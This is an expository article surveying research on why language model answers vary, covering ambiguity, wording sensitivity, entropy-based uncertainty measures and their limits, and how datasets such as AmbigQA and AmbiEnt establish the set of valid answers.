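# Telling real ambiguity from sensitivity to wording in language model outputs

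## What makes a model's answers vary

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities learned from a large body of existing writing. The same model often gives different answers to the same question, and a small change in wording can also change the answer. Researchers want to know how much of this variation comes from the question and how much from the model.

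Some questions have more than one right answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway if the asker means the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson if they mean the 2016 film. A model that sometimes gives one name and sometimes the other has made no factual error.

The question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" is unambiguous, since it fixes the composer, the country and the date. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five rewordings of it, such as "Which Lloyd Webber show made its U.S. debut on December 10, 1993?" They asked the model under test each rewording once and grouped the replies by meaning. The replies fell into more than one group, with a spread of 0.72 on a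 measure that is zero when all replies agree. An ambiguous question can also produce several answers, so the two cases can't be told apart from the replies alone.

### Five sources of variation

A model's answers often vary because the question has several valid answers, as in the Jungle Book case. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis that found ambiguity in 56 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries. However, Tang and colleagues distinguish the answers that a question admits from the answers that a particular model can produce. A model whose training covered only the 2016 film may answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, so consistent answers don't show that the question is clear.

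Wording sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by changes to a prompt that leave its meaning and its valid answers the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured it in 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They switched off random choice in the models, so that only the wording could change the answer, and used automatic checks to discard rewordings that altered the meaning. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 92 to 98 percent of the pairs they examined. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 23 percent of individual questions, the grade under the original wording differed from the most common grade across the set of wordings. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had its grade change on 23 percent of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, yet it scored 16.9 percent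 under both the original wording and the most common grade, because gains and losses cancelled out. Some of these changes are milder than a switch between right and wrong, because the grades for factual questions included "not attempted", and a switch from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a change.

The grade changed on 9 percent of the TruthfulQA questions for GPT-4.1, a far more accurate model in the same study. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on reworded versions of factual questions that it had answered correctly. A single rewording produced a wrong answer on about 10 percent of the questions, and at least one of five rewordings did so on 26 percent. These rates do not represent ordinary use, since Yu and colleagues had trained their rewording program to provoke errors.

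Some changes to a prompt alter the task as well as the wording. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave small models pairs of sentences to classify, with instructions that either asked neutrally how the sentences relate or emphasized contradiction. Emphasizing contradiction changes the task, so a different answer does not prove that the model is unstable.

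Agreement among a model's repeated answers is often a poor guide to whether it has a knowledge gap, meaning that it lacks the information needed to answer. Answers are usually expected to agree when the model has the fact and vary when it is guessing. But Gemma 3 27B consistently replied "The Gangster" when asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, where the reference answer is "The Kentuckian". Taparia and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the fact, or that "first movie" may mean either a first credited role or an earliest appearance on screen. The perfect agreement among the answers does not show which explanation is right.

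A model's answers can vary because of random sampling, which is one way to turn its probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next piece of text, while temperature sampling draws at random, so less probable pieces sometimes come up. Gemma 3 27B consistently and correctly named John Astin as the voice of Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons under greedy decoding, but sometimes named Ted Cassidy under temperature sampling.

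Scoring can add variation that does not come from the model. A program that compares answers character by character counts "0.25" and "1/4" as two answers, so Faghih and colleagues first converted numbers to a common form. For longer text, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares model outputs, but judges can disagree. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a second judge regraded four models. The gap in scores hardly changed for one pair, but the ranking of the other pair, Olmo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, reversed.

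### Ambiguity, underspecification and multi-answer questions

An input can have several valid answers in three different situations. One is ambiguity, where the input has more than one interpretation, or reading, and these have different right answers. For example, the title *The Jungle Book* can refer to either of two films, so a question about it can have a different answer for each.

A prompt is underspecified when it lacks information needed to determine the task or the answer. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where every word is clear but the country is missing. Underspecification and ambiguity often occur together. The snake question is underspecified because it leaves out the year, which also makes it ambiguous by allowing two readings.

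A multi-answer question has a clear meaning but several right answers. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all right answers to "Name one component of the fire triangle". Asking the user what they meant would help with an ambiguous question but would be pointless here. The set of right answers may be endless, as with "Write a poem about AI", which *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) lists among fully specified requests.

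Papers use these terms inconsistently. *LHAW* (2026), which covers long tasks for AI agents, reserves "underspecification" for requests that cannot succeed without the missing information and "semantic ambiguity" for those where each interpretation could lead to a complete answer. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead treats ambiguous words and references as one type of underspecification. Some papers also call sensitivity to wording "ambiguity". Taparia and colleagues, for example, classify the Lloyd Webber result as "input ambiguity". *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives one model an "ambiguity" score of about 60 percent, meaning that the model changed its stated fact on that share of the items when the structure of the prompt changed. A high "ambiguity" score may therefore come from clear questions, so it helps to check what the researchers varied before relying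 on the term.

### Entropy, and two kinds of uncertainty

To measure how far answers vary, researchers first sort them into answer groups, sets of outputs that count as saying the same thing. They then compute the entropy of the groups. If a share *p* of the outputs falls into a group, that group contributes −*p* log *p*, and the entropy is the sum of the contributions:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Suppose ten runs of the snake question give Holloway five times and Johansson five times. With logarithms to base 2, each group contributes 0.5 and the entropy is 1. A split of nine to one gives 0.47, and ten identical answers give 0. With natural logarithms, the even split gives 0.69 instead of 1, so figures from different papers are not always on the same scale. Some researchers, including Taparia and colleagues, weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting all answers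 equally.

Five right answers and five wrong ones to the Lloyd Webber question would also give an entropy of 1. Entropy measures only how spread out the answers are, and there is a proof that the cause of the spread cannot be determined from outputs alone.

Many researchers try to identify why answers vary by dividing uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, as with the outcome of a fair coin toss, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, so better data or a better model could reduce it. Under this scheme, the uncertainty in the snake question looks aleatoric, while uncertainty caused by a gap in the model's knowledge looks epistemic.

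Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the published definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other and lose their meaning once a model can hold a conversation. In their simplest case, a program must estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and its data have ruled out every hypothesis except two, that the outcome is always yes or that it is always no. Epistemic uncertainty is then maximal if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, because the two disagree completely, but close to minimal if it is defined by how many hypotheses remain. Others define it by distance from the training data, which gives no settled answer in this example.

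People also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers call that error irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, but others point out that a curved model would remove it.

Conversation also makes it harder to classify uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. When the user has just typed the snake question, nothing in the text settles which film they mean, so the uncertainty is irreducible and aleatoric. Yet the chatbot could find out by asking, so the same uncertainty is reducible and epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues draw here on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, two engineering researchers who concluded in 2009 that the labels reflect which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

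Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms but ask authors to state exactly what they mean by them. They grant that the words convey a rough intention and remain useful in training, for instance in choosing which examples to learn from next. The objection is strong against anyone who infers a cause from an "aleatoric" score, but much weaker against the five sources above, which are things an experimenter can change.

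### What each source predicts

An experimenter can repeat the prompt, reword it, clarify it or change the scoring method. Clarifying the prompt means narrowing it to one reading, as in "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" The table shows the result to expect if only one source of variation is present and any replacement scoring method is sound.

| Source | Repeat the prompt | Reword it | Clarify it | Change the scoring |
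|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | Spread over valid answers, or one valid answer each time | Same valid answers, perhaps in other proportions | Spread falls for an ambiguous question, but not for a multi-answer question | No change |
| Wording sensitivity | Little spread within one wording | Answers shift between wordings | Answers may shift, since a clarification is also a new wording | No change |
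| Knowledge gap | Scattered guesses, or one steady error | Scattered or new guesses | Spread may fall somewhat | No change |
| Random sampling | Spread that vanishes when sampling is off | Similar spread under each wording | Spread remains unless one answer becomes much more probable | No change |
| Faults in scoring | Apparent spread among equivalent answers | Apparent spread | Apparent spread may remain | Spread or grades change |

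Several sources share predictions in every column, so no single test is enough to tell them all apart. Changing the scoring method can expose faults in scoring, but it cannot distinguish the other four sources. Clarification looks like the most informative test, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) presents a method that labels each uncertain question as ambiguous, as a knowledge gap or as both, and then measures how much clarification reduces the spread of answers. For Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, the spread fell by 37 percent for questions labeled ambiguous and by 24 percent for those labeled knowledge gaps. The larger fall for ambiguity is expected, but a clarification also supplies context that can help a model find a fact, and a fall of 30 percent on a single question would be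 hard to attribute to either cause.

Rewording has a similar weakness, because a model that is guessing may guess differently under each wording. Faghih and colleagues propose a way to tell guessing from knowledge. If even one rewording brings the right answer, they reason, the model probably has the information, since a lucky guess among thousands of possible answers is unlikely. That reasoning works for a question about an obscure date or name, but it is weaker for the Lloyd Webber question, which has only a few well-known musicals to guess from.

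The sources of variation also affect one another. An ambiguous prompt can spread a model's probabilities over several answers, which makes random sampling produce more varied output, so Taparia and colleagues warn against adding up their separate scores. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, divide uncertainty into surface-form, aleatoric, epistemic and operational, the last meaning slips made while generating an answer. They too concede that their scores do not fully separate the sources. A clearer defect is that their surface-form score compares the original question with its rewordings and does not take the answers into account, so a model that gave the same answer to every rewording could still receive a high score.

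### Why the cause matters

When a question is ambiguous, a good response is to ask which reading the user intends, or to give an answer for each reading. When the answers vary because the model is unstable, the user has nothing to clarify, and the right reaction is to distrust the output and check it elsewhere. A system that mistakes instability for ambiguity may present a wrong answer as a legitimate alternative. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may withhold two correct answers. Taparia and colleagues recommend clarifying questions when answers change across rewordings, which is poor advice for the Lloyd Webber question.

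Tang and colleagues propose a rule based on how many of the valid answers a particular model can produce. If it can produce none, it should abstain. If it can produce one, it should give that answer, and if it can produce several, it should respond with a clarifying question. The rule is sensible for the model but can mislead the user. Someone asking about the 1967 film will get the answer "Scarlett Johansson" from a model that covers only the 2016 film, with no hint that the question has another reading.

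Models often identify an input as ambiguous when asked directly, but in ordinary use they answer it without asking for clarification, according to Tang and colleagues' summary of Su and Cardie's (2026) work in *Knowing but Not Showing*. A confident answer is therefore weak evidence that the question had only one reading.

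## Why repeated answers to one prompt cannot settle the question

Several widely used methods for catching a model's errors ask it the same question many times and check whether the answer stays the same. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no such method is reliable when a question may have several right answers, and they measured how far the methods fall short in practice.

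If a model gives different answers about which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes, at least one is wrong, but different answers about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes may all be right.

### Measuring distance from the truth

Tomov and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities over answer groups. Write *p* for the model's probability of giving each answer, and *q* for the probability that each answer has in truth. If a question has one right answer, *q* is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. If it has several, *q* divides the probability among them. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

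−Σ *q* log *p* = −Σ *q* log *q* + Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

The term −Σ *q* log *q* is the entropy of the true distribution. It depends only on the question, and Tomov and colleagues call it aleatoric uncertainty. They call the term Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*) epistemic uncertainty. This term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the model gives little probability to an answer whose true probability is high.

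These definitions are exact enough to satisfy Kirchhof and colleagues, but they require knowing *q*. Someone who repeats a prompt sees only samples from *p*. They can use those samples to estimate the entropy of the model's answers, and many error-detection methods are based on the hope that this entropy tracks the divergence.

### When only one answer is right

When there is a single right answer, the entropy of the truth is zero and the divergence reduces to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.36 if the more common answer is right and 1.20 if the other one is. It can't be lower than 0.36, because no answer has more than 70 percent of the probability. The more evenly a model spreads its answers, the less probability the right one can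 have, so high entropy guarantees a large divergence.

Low entropy gives no such guarantee. A model that splits 95 to 5 between two answers has a divergence of 0.05 if the more frequent answer is right and 3.00 if the other one is. However, a model with a low average divergence can't make errors that large often. If the average divergence over all questions is 0.3, and the model is at least this confident on 80 percent of them, Tomov and colleagues' bound implies that at most about one in eight of its confident answers is wrong.

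That reasoning fails on questions chosen because people tend to get them wrong. The TruthfulQA benchmark tests common misconceptions, which models pick up from human writing and repeat with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used this benchmark to test semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The AUROC was 0.58, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a 58% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen right one, compared with 50% for a score that can't tell them apart.

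### When several answers may be right

Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If the snake question from *The Jungle Book* is equally likely to refer to either film, this split is exactly right and the divergence is zero. For the Lloyd Webber question, where one of the two musicals must be wrong, the same split has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The entropy of the answers is 0.69 in both cases.

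The table extends the example to a model that favors one answer.

| Model's split | True split | Entropy of the model's answers | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 90/10 | 0/100 | 0.33 | 2.30 |

Tomov and colleagues prove that the problem affects every score that depends only on the model's answer distribution. For any such distribution over *K* possible answers, the divergence is zero if the true distribution is the same. If instead the only right answer is the model's least likely one, the model gives it a probability of at most 1/*K*, so the divergence is at least log *K*. The score is the same in both cases because the model's distribution is the same. They call this the non-identifiability of epistemic uncertainty.

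Collecting more answers to the same prompt doesn't help. A hundred runs give a better estimate of the model's distribution than ten, but the proof holds even when that distribution is known exactly.

Asking several different models instead of one has the same problem, because models can disagree when all of them are right. If three models are asked for one component of the fire triangle, one might always say heat, one always fuel and one always oxygen. They disagree as much as three models can, but their combined answers are split evenly over three right answers. Researchers often treat disagreement within such a group, called an ensemble, as a sign that the models lack knowledge, which would be a mistake here.

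The proof shows that a given spread is compatible with very different truths, but not that those truths are equally common. A wide spread would still be a useful warning in a collection made up mostly of clear questions. The difficulty also depends on not knowing how many answers are right. If an experimenter has established by other means that two answers are equally valid, they can interpret the spread by calculating the divergence directly. A model that always gives the same answer is then further from the truth than one that alternates between the two.

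### The test on real questions

To find out how much this matters on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known values of *q*. They took items from AmbigQA and from MAQA, a collection of multi-answer questions, and had a language model rephrase each one to ask for exactly one answer. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" This turned some ambiguous AmbigQA items into multi-answer questions, such as "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" The proof applies to both kinds of question.

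They then estimated how probable each answer should be from how often English Wikipedia states it. For each question, a program searched about 65 million short passages for those that contained both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer. A language model then checked whether each passage stated the fact, since a passage that mentions Steve Jobs and Apple may describe Jobs only as the company's chief executive, not as its founder. For the fire triangle, 31 passages supported heat, 32 fuel and 25 oxygen. They discarded questions in which any answer had no support, which left 468 from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, which they treated as having one right answer each.

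The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. Semantic entropy was computed from 30 answers to each question. The main measure was concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score is also the one on which the model is further from the truth. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the range across models.

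| Method | What it uses | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread over answer groups | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability | Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Shifting attention to relevance | Probabilities weighted by similarity of meaning | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | Whether a suggested answer sways the model | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
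| Probes | The model's internal states | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse on MAQA than on TriviaQA. The ensemble, the most consistent method on TriviaQA, fell to chance level. Iterative prompting also failed, although it was designed for questions with several right answers. It assumes that a model with firm knowledge won't change its answer because of a wrong one inserted in the prompt, and Tomov and colleagues doubt that real models behave that way. Probes are small classifiers or regressions trained on a model's internal activity. The proof doesn't cover them, because they use more than the answer distribution, so the evidence for their decline is only experimental.

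The problem was worse for larger models on MAQA. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often lack the answer and their guesses vary, so a wide spread does indicate ignorance. A larger model has more of the answers, so the remaining spread is a weaker sign of what it lacks.

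Semantic entropy performed clearly above chance on AmbigQA when the task was only to separate questions with a large divergence from those with a small one. For Gemma 3 12B, it reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 on AmbigQA, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues attribute the difference to the many AmbigQA questions for which one answer dominates in Wikipedia. Those behave almost like questions with a single right answer, so the spread of repeated answers is somewhat informative for them.

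### Whether frequency is a fair standard of truth

The weakest part of the experiment is its standard for how often a model should give each answer. Wikipedia supports Elsa in 188 passages and Anna in 91, so by this standard a model should name Elsa two-thirds of the time and Anna one-third. A model that always says "Elsa" is never wrong, but its divergence from the standard is about 0.9, because Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to a valid answer that never appears in the model's samples. This divergence is above 0.69, the threshold they use in some experiments for calling a model uncertain. Their measure therefore penalizes a model for omitting right answers as well as for giving wrong ones, though someone who asked for one princess has no reason to care about the omission.

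Defenders of the standard cite evidence that models do better on facts that appear often in text, and that models' output probabilities correlate with how often those facts appear. An ideal model with unlimited data would also reproduce the frequencies in its training text. They concede that they know of no experiment showing that real models approach those frequencies.

One of two checks on the counts replaced Wikipedia with two large training collections, RedPajama-V1 and the Pile. The estimated distributions were similar, and semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B scored 0.53 to 0.55 on MAQA and 0.60 to 0.66 on AmbigQA across the three sources. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to Wikipedia, but all three estimates rely on the assumption that an answer mentioned more often is more probable.

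The other check treated the counts as uncertain and allowed the true distribution to vary around them. Scores fell further, to 0.50 on MAQA and 0.56 on AmbigQA at the highest level of uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues read this as support for their conclusion, but the support is weak because noise in an answer key pushes any method's score toward chance. Such noise may also have caused some of the original fall.

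Simulation can avoid the problem of estimating the truth. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate imaginary companies, research papers and security audits, then turned each case into a short memo that leaves out some of the facts. Because they specified every rule, they can calculate the exact probability that, say, the company in a memo will default on its debts. They graded the probabilities reported by 16 models against these exact values. The same approach could test repeated answers more cleanly, but the existing tasks are yes-or-no predictions about invented cases, and their uncertainty comes from missing facts rather than from questions with several readings.

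Another way to avoid depending on frequencies is to ask only whether an answer is right. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) counted any valid answer to a question as correct and trained small networks to predict a model's errors from its uncertainty scores. They graded the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Using semantic entropy alone, predictions on AmbigQA scored 0.68 on clear questions and 0.46 on ambiguous ones for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.54 and 0.30 for Qwen3-14B. The spread of a model's answers was therefore a weaker predictor of errors on ambiguous questions, but still well above chance.

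*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the multi-answer dataset, likewise reports that entropy and consistency remain effective for estimating a model's uncertainty when a question has several right answers. This probably conflicts less with Tomov and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Even then, a model whose answers vary more is more likely to give some wrong ones, so variation can help predict mistakes while revealing little about whether the model gives each valid answer the right share of probability.

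The spread of repeated answers is a very poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous, which is a different task from predicting mistakes. Staliūnaitė and colleagues sampled ten answers to each AmbigQA question and tested whether semantic entropy could separate the questions that human annotators had labeled ambiguous from the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and counting the distinct answers gave the same score. This is stronger evidence than the MAQA scores for the claim that repeated answers cannot show whether a question has more than one reading, because the test doesn't involve corpus frequencies.

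In one of their examples, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 for the total and 21 for the levels before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor trained on semantic entropy estimated a 74 percent chance that the model was wrong, although the model's most likely answer was acceptable.

### Stable answers to unclear questions

As the snake question showed, steady answers don't prove that a question is clear. Tomov and colleagues found that for the instruct versions, which are closer to what the public uses, entropy fell to zero on most questions in MAQA and AmbigQA, even though these questions have several right answers. A model that always replies "Scarlett Johansson" may therefore have learned both names and still produce only one.

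Su and Cardie found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. They used 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which annotators had labeled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. They asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous. Separately, they asked the models to answer the questions, and an LLM judge recorded whether each reply contained a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models.

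| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that drew a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The middle column makes the large gap between the first and last columns less impressive. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its 70 percent reflects a tendency to answer "ambiguous" more than an ability to detect ambiguity. GPT-4.1 did distinguish the two, by about 24 percentage points, but it also called more than half of the clarified rewrites ambiguous, although annotators had written these to have a single reading.

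The last column is also limited because the judge had no category for a reply that covers several readings, such as one that names the voice actor in each film, and would count it as an ordinary answer. The rates therefore show that these models almost never asked, but not that they always committed to one reading. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may ask more often.

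Clarifying questions became even rarer when Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9 to 2.4 percent. GPT-4o also became worse at recognizing ambiguity when asked about it, dropping from 80 to 62 percent. A passage that answers one reading seems to make the question look settled, so a system that looks up documents before answering may give more consistent answers even though the question is just as ambiguous.

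The same tendency appears outside factual questions. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 responses from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash to descriptions of social situations where the evidence didn't show what someone meant. Only nine left the person's meaning open. The others typically told a coherent story about the person's motives or gave advice as if the motives were known.

People also commit to one reading of an ambiguous instruction without asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied a building task in which one person gives instructions and another carries them out. Builders seldom asked about ambiguous phrases. One builder, told to do "the same thing" on the other side, guessed what that meant and later found that a lot of work had to be mirrored. Guessing is often a sensible way to save time when a partner is watching and can object, but a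 chatbot user sees only the answer.

A model's internal states sometimes carry information about ambiguity that doesn't show in its answers. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either person may have the telescope, were ambiguous. The models were right only 36 to 53 percent of the time, while probes trained on their internal states reached about 90 percent. The 90 percent figure comes from 142 variants of one sentence, which differ mainly in a noun, so a probe could succeed by learning that telescopes and binoculars are for seeing while dresses and books are not. On the far more varied questions in AmbigQA, Staliūnaitė and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.54 from the spread of its answers.

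## Establishing which answers are valid

Repeated answers can't show how many right answers a question has, so an experimenter has to establish that by other means, preferably before looking at the model's output. Someone who has seen a wrong answer may be tempted to invent a reading that makes it acceptable. The valid answer set contains every answer that is right under at least one reading. It can come from annotators who search for the readings, from disagreements among people who label the same item, or from clarifications written by a language model. The set doesn't show how often each answer should occur. Tomov and colleagues tried to estimate those frequencies from Wikipedia.

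### Annotators who search for every reading

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gave 14,042 Google queries from Natural Questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer. If they found several, they edited the question slightly for each one so that only that answer was right. Two workers did this separately for each of the 4,006 development and test questions, and another worker reviewed their answers unless the two lists matched exactly. The 10,036 training questions had one worker each and no review.

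Many possible readings of a question become apparent only when someone searches for the answer. For "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", Wikipedia gives both a London premiere on November 4, 2001 and a general release on November 16. In a sample of 100 items, the most common problem, at 39 percent, was that the question could refer to more than one event. One question asked when a television couple got married, but they had married informally in one season and legally in another.

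Finding every answer proved much harder than judging a proposed one. Min and colleagues compared lists by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that are listed). Two workers' lists for the same question had an average F1 of 61 percent, while the workers and the researchers reached 89 percent on a sample of 50 reviews. A second searcher also seems to uncover more ambiguity. Development questions, which had two searchers each, had several answers 51 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for training questions, which had one. Min and colleagues suspect that the single workers missed some answers, so a question with one listed answer may still be ambiguous.

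The lists also contain invalid answers. Tang and colleagues examined AmbigQA questions by hand and found that annotators had split "Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?" into separate questions for 2015, 2016 and 2017, although the original is only about the present. The annotators were probably following an instruction to rewrite time-dependent questions for up to three recent dates. Other entries missed a reading, repeated an answer or gave a wrong date. The researchers repaired 96 questions and wrote four new ones to make a cleaner set, AmbigQA-HQ. Because they picked questions that suited this purpose, their examples don't show how common each fault is.

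CondAmbigQA, another descendant of AmbigQA, pairs each of 2,000 ambiguous queries with a set of conditions describing what the asker may have had in mind. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* so that they could assign one intention to a simulated user and grade an assistant against the matching answer.

Some questions have no useful list of valid answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) does not score responses to clear but open-ended questions, because those questions have no finite set of right answers. It also excludes questions such as "Who won?", where the only sensible clarifying question is a general request for more detail.

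Fixed labels make it easier to list every valid answer. In natural language inference, an annotator decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, so no pair can have more than three valid answers. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this format for AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 English pairs, 35 percent of which have more than one valid label. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" may express a worry that this happened or report that it did. The statement that the cat was not hit contradicts only the second reading.

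Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 of the pairs themselves. For the rest, they had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, imitate groups of pairs that included one on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They kept a new pair if a trained classifier gave at least 5 percent probability to more than one label. Two linguistics students then labeled each pair independently. When a student chose more than one label, they wrote a clarification for each. One of the researchers merged the students' work and could add readings that both had missed. The students examined 2,616 pairs, and 1,503 remained after they and the researchers discarded poor ones.

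As a check, nine crowdworkers labeled each ambiguous pair. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.67 when they labeled clarified versions. They accepted 97 percent of the annotators' readings as possible, but this is less impressive because they also accepted 47 percent of the decoys. The decoys were sentences machine-translated into Yoruba and back, which often changed the meaning slightly.

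AmbiEnt covers only ambiguity that changes the label, so a pair with one label may still contain an ambiguous sentence. Liu and colleagues chose this limit because a full list of readings can be unmanageable. In one collection of parsed sentences, 5 percent had at least 650,000 possible analyses.

Researchers who build ambiguity into their sentences don't have to search for the possible readings. Karamolegkou and colleagues started from 40 ambiguous sentences and made variants, mostly by replacing a key word. In the sentence about the woman with the telescope, changing "telescope" to "binoculars" keeps both readings, but changing it to "book" removes one. Three annotators labeled half of the 1,529 sentences. Their agreement on whether a replacement preserved the ambiguity was about 98 percent for random and rhyming words but 84 percent for synonyms.

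### Disagreement among annotators

When crowdworkers chose different labels for the cat sentence, both labels were right. Annotators also disagree when one of them misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button, and the labels alone don't show whether both are right or one is a mistake.

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs, choosing as many labels as they thought fit and writing a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and marked whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still approved their own reason.

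In one pair, the first sentence puts the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second gives a possible price of $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents, not dollars, but later rejected that reason. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason. The label is therefore an error by the study's definition, but a majority vote of the other annotators would make it valid.

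The second round reduced the number of labels from 878 to 749, or from 1.76 to 1.50 per pair, and agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted, 642 remained and agreement reached 0.69. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the discarded labels were wrong, because the annotators had just read everyone else's reasons and some may have given up an unusual but defensible reading.

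Annotators' judgments of each other's labels identify errors better than rarity does, though using rarity would be cheaper. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how likely they were to be errors and scored each ranking by average precision, on which a random order gets 14.7 percent. Ranking labels by how few of the other three annotators had approved them scored 46.5 percent, while ranking them by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them scored 32.5 percent. GPT-4, which also read the reasons given for the labels, scored 31.3 percent.

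*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds. The models gave reasons for almost every label, and three of the four explained all three labels for practically every pair. When the models rated their own reasons, ten of the twelve set-ups scored within about five points of random order at ranking errors. The best set-up, Llama 3.3 70B given the reasons from all four models, scored 26.8 percent.

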